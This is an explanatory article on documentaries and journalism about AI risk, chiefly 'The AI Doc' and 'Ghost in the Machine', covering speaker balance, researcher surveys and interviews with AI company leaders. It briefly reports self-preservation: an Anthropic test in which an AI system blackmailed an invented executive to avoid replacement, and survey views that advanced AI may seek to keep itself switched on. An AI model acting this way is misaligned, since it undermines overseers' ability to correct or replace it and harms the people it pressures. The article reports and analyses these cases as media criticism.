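# Documentaries and popular media on AI risk: access to leaders, emotional storytelling and explanation

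## Films and long-form journalism about AI risk, and what they try to do

Documentaries and long-form journalism about AI risk explain to a general audience how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm. They include feature films, television reports, online videos, podcasts, magazine investigations and books. Their makers usually interview researchers, campaigners and company executives, and place the interviews within a story. Many end by asking the audience to act, for example by joining a campaign. Such works existed before 2022, but interest grew quickly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November of that year. One much-debated recent example is the film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026.

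### The forms

Feature documentaries take the longest to make. *The AI Doc* runs for 104 minutes and took almost three years to reach audiences. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, its makers interviewed more than 40 people on camera and collected about 3,300 pages of transcripts. Diane Becker, one of the producers, said the film was out of date from the minute work began.

Online videos are much quicker to make. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours started a YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retells "AI 2027", a written scenario of how AI might develop over a few years. In a retrospective that December, 80,000 Hours reported that the video took about nine weeks to produce and cost about $160,000, including staff time. The video lasts a little over half an hour and had 8.9 million views by then. *The AI Doc*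 made about $1.3 million at the box office, or about 100,000 tickets at ordinary prices. Comparing views with tickets overstates the video's relative audience, since a view can last a few seconds and the average viewer watched 29% of the video.

Broadcasters compete for the same viewers. The BBC World Service made its own report on the scenario, *AI2027: Is this how AI might destroy humanity?*, which 80,000 Hours describes as unusually successful for the BBC. A television report is normally shorter than a feature and follows a newsroom's standing editorial rules. It can also reach people who weren't looking for the subject.

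A podcast needs no pictures and can stay with one person for an hour. Longview's *The Last Invention*, a serial about the AI debate, devoted an episode to interviewing a man facing a criminal complaint. He explained how he came to believe that humanity's survival depends on stopping artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The credits name six people who reported and produced that episode, so even a podcast takes a team when its makers do their own reporting.

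Magazine investigations and books rely more than films do on documents and on sources who would not appear on camera. Karen Hao investigated OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 and published a book about the company, *Empire of AI*, in 2025. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* recommends the book to anyone who wants more than the film offers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building AI smarter than people would kill everyone, while the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that the industry's grand claims are hype. A book has room for a complete argument but takes many hours to read.

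### What "AI risk" covers, and why informed people disagree

AI risk is the possibility that AI causes serious harm, and some of that harm has already happened. Shortly before *The AI Doc* premiered in January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began producing sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) points out that the filmmakers had finished too early to include this. The film does cover deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio of real people), suicides connected with ChatGPT and environmental harm from data centres. Larger dangers include mass unemployment and cheap, universal surveillance. The most extreme is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

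The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, set out the case for extinction risk for the film's viewers in *The AI Doc: Your Questions Answered* (2026). MIRI argues that an AI that solved problems better than people would probably not think as people do or want what they want, but could still set goals and pursue them tenaciously. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. If researchers fail to solve it, a more capable system is more dangerous.

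People who know the field well dispute different parts of this argument. MIRI expects very large improvements if the trend of the past five years holds, so a reader who thinks the trend will stall has little reason to accept the rest. That doubt is weaker than it was, because AI systems kept improving through 2026. People also disagree about whether AI is like earlier technology. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who speaks for the optimists in *The AI Doc*, argues that technology has improved human life throughout history and will do so again. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review: The AI Doc*, accepts the history but denies that it shows AI will do the same, because earlier tools did not think better than their users.

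In an interview with KQED, Bender and Hanna described AI "boosters" and "doomers" as two sides of the same coin. They question the idea that ever more powerful AI is inevitable, and they think the argument about a distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms that companies are causing now. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt endorses the complaint that extinction is an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. People who worry about extinction answer that even a modest chance of it would justify action. No one can test extinction directly, so both camps argue from trends, tests on existing systems and analogies, which they weigh differently.

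### A short history

Chris Paine's 78-minute film *Do You Trust This Computer?* came out in April 2018. Paine interviewed Musk, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and well over a dozen other researchers, authors and executives, on subjects from robotic surgery to autonomous weapons. Musk paid towards a weekend of free streaming. Vice's *'Do You Trust This Computer' Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing About AI* called the film a montage of soundbites. The reviewer objected mainly that Paine never asked the industry leaders he interviewed what their own companies were doing to prevent the future they described. Critics of later films have made the same objection.

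*The Social Dilemma* (2020) dealt with social media, but it gave campaigners on AI a model. The film made Tristan Harris, a former Google designer and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, widely known. In 2023 Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" and released it as a video. Weiss-Blatt traces *The AI Doc* to that talk, citing a podcast in which the producers told Harris that he had approached them about generative AI and that they chose their subject after watching the talk. Daniel Kwan, one of those producers, gives a less specific account in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, recalling that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" got in touch the week after the 2023 Oscars.

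The online videos came next. AI in Context followed its first video with one about a 2025 incident in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours reported that the first had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million by March 2026.

Several feature films then reached audiences within months of each other. Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, a history of the ideas behind AI, opened at the Sundance Film Festival one day before *The AI Doc*. Adam Bhala Lough's *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, first shown in 2025, had a limited cinema release in 2026. Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* played at the Tribeca festival in June. In a review, Weitzman (2026) found it both enlightening and ominous.

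### "The AI Doc"

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell, who makes short documentaries with handmade animation. Kwan and Jonathan Wang, both of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, produced it with Shane Boris, Diane Becker and Ted Tremper. Roher is also the main character. His wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, is pregnant with their first child, and he asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Tyrell was about to become a father too. Silverstein (2026), in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, reports that the team spoke to roughly 140 people before choosing whom to film.

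After a short primer on how the technology works, the film moves through five stages:

1. **Warnings.** Yudkowsky and others tell Roher that AI may wipe out humanity, and he is terrified.
2. **Optimism.** Lindy says she needs him to find some hope. Diamandis and other enthusiasts promise abundance, better medicine and longer lives.
3. **Present harms.** Bender, the researcher Timnit Gebru and others turn to the harm AI does today, including deepfakes and inequality. The discussion then widens to the race between companies.
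4. **Company leaders.** Roher concludes that a handful of chief executives hold the power, and he interviews Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
5. **Call to action.** After a false ending, the film urges viewers to press for political action and shows a QR code that leads to a website.

The order matters because Roher's mood changes with each group, and the audience's is meant to change with it. But in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) point out that many clips in the third stage come from people viewers have already met, so the editing partly creates Roher's apparent journey from one group to the next. Bender was one of the film's interviewees. Explaining the title, Roher told the Associated Press that he expects both apocalypse and benefit at once, and takes comfort in the thought that people can still steer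 the outcome.

The film premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026, and Focus Features released it in American cinemas on 27 March. It later streamed on Peacock. On 15 September, the Center for Humane Technology announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that the film was on Netflix, and asked readers to share it with five people and host a screening. Three of the organisation's founders appear in the film.

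Most professional critics liked *The A.I. Doc*, and Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews as positive. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, praised Roher for starting a conversation instead of delivering a verdict, but wanted much more about who would be left out of the promised benefits. Book and Film Globe's *'The A.I. Doc' Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* (2026) gave the film four stars out of five and called it an urgent primer, but criticized its sentimentality.

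TheWrap's critic complained that Roher and Tyrell gave equal credence to both sides and ignored the executives' conflict of interest. Muldowney and Bender saw the film as hype for the industry. Weiss-Blatt thought it favoured the doomers through false balance, presenting views as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal. Zvi makes light of such attacks because the critics cannot agree which side the film is on. Their disagreement is a weaker defence than it seems, because all three reviews object that Roher let speakers' claims pass unchallenged, and a director can do that for every side at once.

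### Three aims that can conflict

Filmmakers and journalists covering AI risk generally want to reach a large audience, get powerful people to take part and explain the subject well. These aims can conflict, but they can also support each other. A famous executive, for example, attracts viewers and may explain a company's plans better than any outsider could.

Producers of media about AI risk have to decide how much explanation and argument to include for their audience. Tremper says that *The AI Doc* assumes "zero knowledge", and that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, understood it. Zvi, who admired the film, does not remember hearing the word "alignment" in it. The 80,000 Hours team looks for stories that can convey technical points and avoids pure explainers. The team says one critic objected that its first video made no argument, but thought the second did better.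 The second drew under a third as many views, but the videos covered different topics and the first was three months older, so the comparison does not show that including an argument reduces viewership.

Access is the chance to interview or film people who can refuse. Tremper sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and received six replies. After many off-the-record conversations, those six people helped the team reach the chief executives. A producer who has spent years earning trust this way has a reason to avoid questions that would lose it. Other film-makers never get that far. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman ignored Lough's interview requests, so Lough built a chatbot that imitates Altman and put it in his film. The chatbot gave Lough a character to film, but its answers did not represent OpenAI.

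The wish for an audience can also lead to sensationalism, which makes a claim seem more alarming or exciting than its evidence warrants. In its article on the premiere, the Sundance festival wrote that an AI system had learned to blackmail a chief executive because it "feared it would be replaced". The incident was a test by Anthropic with an invented target, and Weiss-Blatt adds that the researchers tried hundreds of prompts before they got that result. The test is still worth knowing about, but a reader of the Sundance article would think the AI system had threatened a real person.

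Promotional framing serves the interests of a company or cause while appearing to be independent reporting. In *Do You Trust This Computer?* Paine filmed Rana el Kaliouby, then head of the company Affectiva, as she taught first-graders how software recognises a smile or a frown. Paine left out that Affectiva was developing the software to help advertisers target consumers, as Vice's reviewer noted.

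## Choosing the speakers and balancing them

Few viewers can check claims about AI for themselves, so they depend heavily on the film-maker's choice of speakers. The film-maker also decides who counts as an expert, how much time each camp gets and the order in which they appear. A film can let opponents answer one another or give each camp a separate block. Blocks are easier for a newcomer to follow, and nobody loses an argument by being slow to reply. But speakers in a block never have to answer an objection, and the first camp frames the question for everyone after it. *The AI Doc* uses blocks and puts the warnings first, and much of the criticism of its balance stems from that choice.

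### Who counts as an expert

The label "AI expert" covers people who know different things. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues sort speakers by their kind of knowledge as well as by where they work. Some can build AI applications but may be unable to explain how the technology works. Others study it and can explain its workings, effects and limits. Ethicists and specialist reporters do neither, but have learned enough to judge the technology morally or describe it to others. Lüders and colleagues separate all these people from politicians, ordinary users and people harmed by AI, who know about laws or their own experience.

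A film may need speakers with several kinds of knowledge. The head of a company knows its plans, while an outside researcher has less reason to praise its products. Neither has a record of predicting human extinction, so their job titles are little evidence that they are right about it, and viewers have to weigh the argument itself.

Choosing famous speakers is easy and helps to sell a film, but people can become famous by running a company or holding a striking view, neither of which shows how much they know. Muldowney and Bender suspect that Roher took most of his experts from a list of 100 people in AI that *TIME* published in 2023. Reporters have also long gone back to the same names. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites research on 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of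 the space that the media gave to such scholars.

### Whom AI coverage quotes, and which harms it stresses

Complaints about the choice of speakers predate ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 analysis by researchers in Oxford of eight months of AI reporting by six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand.

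Later counts differ from place to place. Lüders and colleagues examined 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Business people and scientists were almost equally common, at 30.1% and 29.8% of the 1,247 speakers counted, but many of the scientists spoke about ethics and social consequences. Among speakers with some expertise in the technology, about 41% were builders and only 20% offered knowledge gained by studying it. These two figures are rough because the coders did not always agree on how to classify a speaker. Even so, a film-maker who invites one professor for every executive could leave viewers without an outside account of what the technology can do.

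In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) sampled coverage in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024. She found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, while only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society groups. Reporters called industry staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat does not give her sample size, and three months of one newspaper can't represent the whole press. Her point about wording still applies to films, where a caption can make one speaker look like an authority and another like a dissenter.

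The AI harms covered in the news are mostly more immediate than extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries. They used a language model to identify and classify the harms, and checked samples of its output by hand. In the American articles, socioeconomic and environmental harm came up most often (37.3%), followed by deliberate misuse (31.1%). Failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes warnings of extinction, appeared in 20%. Within that category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots, and right-leaning ones about catastrophe and loss of control.

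*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, covers 27 countries and ranks existential risk fifth of six kinds of harm by how often it appeared. By September 2026 the newsletter Creative Good was complaining, in *Ghost in the Machine shows what we're fighting against* (2026), that the mainstream media seemed to want to report only on whether AI would kill everyone. That is one writer's impression, but both of the researchers' samples end in 2024, so they can't rule it out.

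North American coverage of AI is more negative than coverage elsewhere, though AI may not be the main reason. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared articles published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It used language models to infer the moral of each story and judge its tone. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But about 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were also negative.

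When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5. The adjustment may remove too much, since worry about AI can itself make an article negative. Still, a film-maker who adds optimists to offset gloomy AI coverage may be responding to the general negativity of the North American press. Viewers in India or the Middle East have probably seen more hopeful coverage.

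### The charge of false balance

In her review for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt begins her charge of false balance with the cast. She names five "doomers", including Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks and Connor Leahy, and adds Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as populists. She names only two boosters, Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon. She argues that placing the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, is not balance.

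Weiss-Blatt also objects that the worst predictions come first and set the tone. She complains that Roher left out positions that would have helped viewers understand where his speakers stand, such as Yudkowsky's written statement that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and Leahy's call for a 20-year pause in AI development. She says the film shows Harris standing between the two camps and gradually adopts his view, but she does not regard him as neutral, partly because of who has funded his organisation.

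Her points about missing background are good ones, because viewers would listen differently to someone they knew wanted a 20-year halt. Her remark about Yudkowsky's fan fiction is a poor one, since he also co-founded MIRI and his hobbies have no bearing on whether his argument is sound. A larger problem is that she assumes the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. Even a complete lack of evidence for the danger would not be overwhelming evidence of safety.

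Bender thinks the film balances the wrong things. She agreed to be interviewed because she believed Roher wanted to make sense of the discussion about AI for his audience. She and Muldowney write that the finished film lumps together the many technologies that companies sell as "AI" and confuses them with imaginary technology that both doomers and boosters expect to follow from enough computing power and data. If the two camps share that premise, a debate over whether the result will be wonderful or deadly leaves out people who doubt it will arrive. The film includes such people, Bender among them, but only after the other two camps have framed the debate.

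Bender's complaint about structure holds even if she is wrong about the technology, because viewers should hear the case against an assumption before they spend an hour on what follows from it.

Zvi defends Roher's decision to let the camps speak without a rebuttal. He says the optimists argue almost entirely from technology's past benefits, and that Roher let them do so in a way they accept as fair. Zvi argues that this lets outsiders see for themselves that the optimists have no answer to the warnings. The film later returns to the first camp, where Harris and others readily agree that the benefits are real but deny that this removes the danger. Zvi can also cite praise from both sides. Verdon, who writes online as Beff Jezos, called the film pretty balanced in the end, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI recommended it.

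The trouble with this defence is that viewers see only what Roher asked and what was kept in the edit. An optimist who gives no argument on screen may not have had one, or it may be in the 3,300 pages of transcripts. Zvi himself passes on a remark by the economist Robin Hanson that there are better arguments for thinking extinction unlikely, and adds that no one seems to have presented them. The people best placed to present them may not have been in that part of the film. Diamandis is enthusiastic about technology in general, but answering the warnings required someone with technical reasons to think that engineers can keep AI under control. Viewers can reasonably conclude that these optimists gave a poor answer, but not that nobody has a better one.

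### What surveys of researchers show

A charge of false balance is strongest where the evidence is settled. A programme that gave equal time to someone who denies that the climate is warming would mislead its audience, because scientists have measured the warming. No one can measure the risk of extinction from AI in this way. Surveys of AI researchers are an imperfect substitute for measurement, but they show whether the people who warn of extinction are a fringe.

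The best-known survey, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5%, but some gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the same survey, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

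So most of these researchers thought such an outcome unlikely, but few seem to have ruled it out. Opinions may have shifted since 2023, as AI has advanced so much. The results also depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked the audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5% before anyone had spoken.

Estimates from well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the people on the list do not all mean the same thing by "doom". But two of the people who warn about AI in the film, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks, are listed at more than 95% and more than 80%, far above the researchers' median.

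Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. One group regards AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. Answers also varied greatly by profession. Asked whether catastrophic risks were overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A film-maker who recruits from only one of these professions has therefore largely decided how serious the risk will appear in the film.

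Many people in the survey would not have fit either of the film's first two camps. Field found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who takes a danger seriously and thinks others exaggerate it would be a useful guest, but is hard to place in a film that moves from terror to hope.

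Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who find the worry unconvincing might not read about it. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, so his percentages may not hold for the field as a whole.

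These surveys are evidence against the strong form of Weiss-Blatt's charge. So many researchers see a real chance of extinction that a film is not misleading merely because it lets people warn of it. The surveys do support the narrower complaint that Roher gave the opening to people whose estimates are far above those of most researchers. Viewers would be badly mistaken to take Yudkowsky for a typical AI researcher.

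### "Ghost in the Machine"

Valerie Veatch did not try to balance the camps. Her 110-minute *Ghost in the Machine* argues that today's AI grew out of racist ideas about intelligence. PBS's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) lists its television premiere as 14 September. Veatch told anlen and Cizek, in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in 'Ghost in the Machine'*, that the project began when she joined a group of artists trying out Sora, OpenAI's video generator. She found that it produced racial stereotypes and sexualised women unprompted, and that OpenAI did not seem to care. She paid for most of the film herself and recorded nearly 40 interviews over Zoom.

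Most of her speakers are scholars, including historians, philosophers and computer scientists. Adams (2026), in *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary*, describes how they trace methods now used in machine learning to Karl Pearson and other statisticians who developed them to support eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. William Shockley, whose company brought silicon to Silicon Valley, appears in an old television interview proposing a bonus for people who agree to be sterilised. The film also shows the computer scientist John McCarthy explaining that he and his colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" to describe their work to possible funders. Later parts cover data workers in Kenya and the environmental effects of data centres.

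Reviewers disagreed about the result. InSession Film's *'Ghost in the Machine' is Already Behind the Times* (2026) complained of too much exposition but praised the way Veatch sets century-old rhetoric beside the language of Altman and Musk. Bender, who appears in both films, wrote with Muldowney that Veatch leaves viewers better informed than Roher does. Veatch's film supports Bender's own view, but Bender has a point that Veatch followed up footnotes and brought in fields that Roher's film hardly touches.

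Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost in the Machine' draws a damning line* notes that Veatch also leaves out the potential benefits of AI. She told anlen and Cizek that the idea of a computer that can think and will replace humanity "is a lie", a much firmer position than most researchers in the 2023 survey took. Her history also doesn't settle how useful or dangerous AI will be. Pearson's racism is a reason to look for bias in methods of ranking people, but a statistical technique can work regardless of what its inventor believed.

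Still, Veatch doesn't pretend to weigh the camps against each other, so she isn't guilty of false balance. TheWrap's *'Ghost in the Machine' Review* (2026) approvingly calls her film a crusade, and viewers will probably recognise it as one. Roher's choice of speakers is harder to judge because he presents himself as a worried father simply following his own questions.

Veatch put a label in the corner of the screen because her friends and family could not tell which images were AI-generated. Other film-makers could borrow the idea and use an equally short caption to state what a speaker wants done about AI.

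### How a viewer can judge the selection

Counting the minutes that each camp gets is a poor test, because fair shares depend on the evidence and on what the film claims to be. It is more useful to check:

- whether the captions give each speaker's employer and position, or merely say "AI expert";
- whether speakers keep to what they know, since an engineer who built a system has no special knowledge of what it will do to wages;
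- whether the person who replies to a claim disputes that claim, as a researcher who thinks AI is controllable would, or changes the subject to better medicine;
- whether the film-maker ever puts one side's best objection to the other and shows the answer;
- whether a speaker who gives a probability of disaster is near the middle of the field or at one end, and whether the film tells you;
- whether a "new" group of speakers includes people from earlier groups, as in *The AI Doc*;
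- who speaks last, and whether the call to action comes from the same camp.

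## Interviewing the leaders of AI companies

Chief executives are the hardest interviewees for a film-maker to replace. If one safety researcher refuses to appear, another can usually make a similar argument, but only Sam Altman can state his own plans on the record. This gives the leaders of AI companies bargaining power over anyone who wants to film them.

### What each side gains

Leaders who agree to an interview reach a large audience, can answer critics in their own words, and have a chance to seem thoughtful in a film that may well come out without them. But they give up control of the edit, which is a risk when their companies depend on investors and regulators, so refusing is often safer. Silverstein calls the absence of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from *The AI Doc* conspicuous, but adds that the film doesn't dwell on it.

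Interviewing the leader of an AI company gives a documentary maker a first-hand account of the company's plans and a well-known person to feature in the trailer. CCStartup (2026) describes the trailer for *The AI Doc*, in which Roher asks Altman to promise that AI will go well and Altman replies, "That is impossible." Some makers need a famous interviewee before they start. Nolan reports in *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI* (2026) that Adam Bhala Lough had promised studios an interview with Altman. A director who has made such a promise can hardly give up the interview if the company asks for easy questions.

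Journalists who hope for further interviews can soften their questions even when nobody asks them to. James Westphal and David Deephouse surveyed chief executives and journalists for *Avoiding Bad Press* (2011) and found that journalists wrote less negatively about executives who had flattered them or done them favours. Journalists who knew that an executive had cut off a colleague over critical coverage also became more cautious. The research predates the AI boom and doesn't show how often this happens at AI companies, but there is at least one clear case.

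Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's offices in 2019 for a profile in *MIT Technology Review*. The company disliked the profile and refused to speak to her for three years. In April 2025, shortly before her book came out, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about it, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He said that no book would get everything right but that these two authors were trying to.

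This pressure is weaker for someone making a single film than for a reporter who covers the industry weekly. Once Roher had filmed Altman, he didn't need Altman again. But he was seeking interviews with several leaders at once, and a hostile interview with the first could have led the others to refuse. A film-maker who wants to ask hard questions therefore has a reason to film the most cautious leader first.

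Companies can also attach conditions to an interview, and each kind limits it differently:

- A list of agreed topics can remove a subject altogether, and viewers can't miss a question that they never knew was off limits.
- A short time slot rewards long answers, because each minute on a prepared point leaves less time for a follow-up.
- A press officer in the room can interrupt, and also reminds the speaker to keep to the company's position.
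- A right to review quotations or footage lets the company withdraw a remark after seeing how it sounds.

Letting a company approve its quotations is the most damaging of these conditions, since the remarks it would most like to withdraw are often the informative ones. In 2012 *The New York Times* told its reporters to refuse if a source demanded quote approval in exchange for an interview. Asking a source to check a technical detail is different, as long as the reporter decides what to do with the answer.

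### How "The AI Doc" got three leaders out of five

Roher wanted to interview the heads of five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. He recalls in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that most of them first said no. Ted Tremper, the producer in charge of bookings, kept going back to them. Tremper, who had worked on *The Daily Show* and the second *Borat* film, expected to stay five or six weeks but stayed for two and a half years.

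Kwan told Focus Features that Tremper in effect mapped where everyone in the industry stood, then won people's trust from the bottom up. Roher told TheWrap about a "full-court press" in which the team looked for anyone who knew a chief executive's chief of staff or his child's babysitter.

Roher eventually interviewed Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but Zuckerberg declined. Silverstein writes that Musk declined too, while Roher told Toronto Life that Musk agreed and then "ghosted us at the last minute". Roher was there, so his account is probably more accurate. It also shows that filmmakers can't rely on an agreement to appear, even after years of work.

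These accounts explain how the team reached the leaders, but none mentions what the companies asked for in return. Sundance Collab's *Spotlight Producers Diane Becker and Ted Tremper on Making THE AI DOC* (2026) advertised a session that covered, among other topics, keeping editorial independence when participants are so powerful, so the producers evidently saw the problem. Viewers would still benefit from knowing whether Altman's staff chose the topics or sat beside the camera. If there were no conditions, saying so would have made the interviews more credible.

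### What the leaders said

According to Zvi, Altman was friendly and sombre. He and Roher congratulated each other on starting families, and Altman agreed that the whole thing was scary. When asked how to make AI safe, he described testing and "iterative deployment", which means releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from what goes wrong. He added that OpenAI could use its lead over competitors to be careful. Zvi doubts that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic even then.

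Amodei said companies would need the government's help with safety and with coordinating among themselves. Hassabis said coordination would have to be international, and talked about the benefits he hopes for. None of the three told Roher that his company had solved the problem.

Amodei also made one of the film's bleakest remarks. Liedtke's *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing AI to a train: "You can't step in front of the train and stop it." He says that anyone who tries will just get squished. The remark is striking because Amodei runs one of the companies developing AI, and it raises the question of what Anthropic would do if its main competitors agreed to slow down, and what it could do before they agreed.

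Two of the film-makers, Tyrell and Tremper, have since named inevitability, the idea that no one can stop or steer AI, as the claim they trust least, in Info-Tech Research Group's *The Most Insidious AI Narrative*. Tremper's counterexample is human cloning, which he says countries have chosen not to pursue despite strong incentives. The comparison isn't perfect, because nobody was making billions of dollars from human cloning when governments restricted it. But an objection like this would have made Amodei explain which part of the process he thinks is unstoppable.

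### "You shouldn't"

When asked why anyone should trust him, Altman answers, "You shouldn't." The answer is appealing because he seems to agree with his critics, while most executives would have listed their good intentions. He is also right that a technology this important shouldn't depend on one person's character.

Altman tells people not to trust him, but his answer doesn't say who should be able to stop him if he is wrong. Without that, OpenAI can carry on exactly as before, and the audience may trust him a little more for having given the warning.

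Altman had given a fuller version to a Bloomberg interviewer in June 2023. He said that people shouldn't trust him, that no one person should be trusted with this, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him five months later, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. He met Roher after the board had used this power and failed to keep him out.

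We can date the film interview roughly. Altman tells Roher that he is expecting a child in March, and his first child arrived early, in February 2025. An interviewer preparing at that time could have drawn on the public record for several follow-up questions:

1. You said in 2023 that the board's power to fire you was important. It fired you and you came back. Who can remove you now, and would it work?
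2. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". What did you change after he left?
3. That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. You apologised and said you hadn't known. If we shouldn't trust you, how can we learn what is happening from people who fear losing their savings?

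Altman might have had good answers to these questions. OpenAI said it would not enforce the clauses about shares, and an outside law firm's review in 2024 concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Viewers who heard him give those answers would learn something about how OpenAI is governed, while "You shouldn't" on its own mostly shows them his manner.

Tremper seems to have reached the same conclusion. He told Info-Tech Research Group that people should never trust lab leaders, because the stakes are too high "to just operate on trust", and that outsiders need to verify what the leaders say.

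### Was the film too gentle?

TheWrap's critic faulted the film for ignoring the executives' conflict of interest and noted how cheerfully they tell Roher to have children. The film could have explained their financial stake in rapid adoption in a few seconds of narration. A first-time viewer needs to know about that stake, though it doesn't make the executives wrong, and whether their warnings and promises are marketing is a separate question.

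Zvi agrees that Roher did not grill the leaders, and thinks he was right not to. In his view, Roher lacked the knowledge to ask the hard questions a specialist would, and did better to keep the leaders talking earnestly. The producer Jonathan Wang told Focus Features that Roher's gift was stopping people who said something too complex and asking, "What exactly does that mean?"

Asking the leader of an AI company to explain a term in plain words can be more useful than it sounds. Experts often let one another use a phrase such as "iterative deployment" without comment. A leader who has to explain it must admit that the public will be using each system while the company finds out what is wrong with it. An interviewer with no technical training can then ask what happens if a mistake can't be undone.

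There is less evidence that Roher's friendliness made these leaders more frank. Altman had already said "You shouldn't" to a business journalist in front of an audience, and Liedtke notes that Amodei's remark about the train anticipates themes in an essay Amodei himself published. Neither man seems to have told Roher a secret because he was friendly, though his friendliness may well have helped him get the interviews.

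Roher told Toronto Life that Altman was the scariest of the three leaders. He called him a "genius communicator" but found his views on how companies are releasing AI "insufficient". He complained that Amodei talks about the industry as if it were a high school. He also wondered whether Amodei seemed less grounded because he had no children, but immediately admitted that this was unfair. He preferred Hassabis, whom he found humble and curious. Personal impressions like these are a poor guide to how a company will behave. Roher's complaint about the release of AI was much more useful, and would have been worth putting to Altman.

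The argument about tone also overlooks editing. A live interviewer has to challenge a claim on the spot or let it go, but a documentary-maker has months to respond. Roher could have been friendly during the interview and then followed "You shouldn't" with ten seconds on the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. According to TheWrap, as many as 12 people at a time were acting as directors, producers and editors, so he also had plenty of help with the research. His lack of expertise explains the questions he didn't think of, but the team had time to supply the missing facts.

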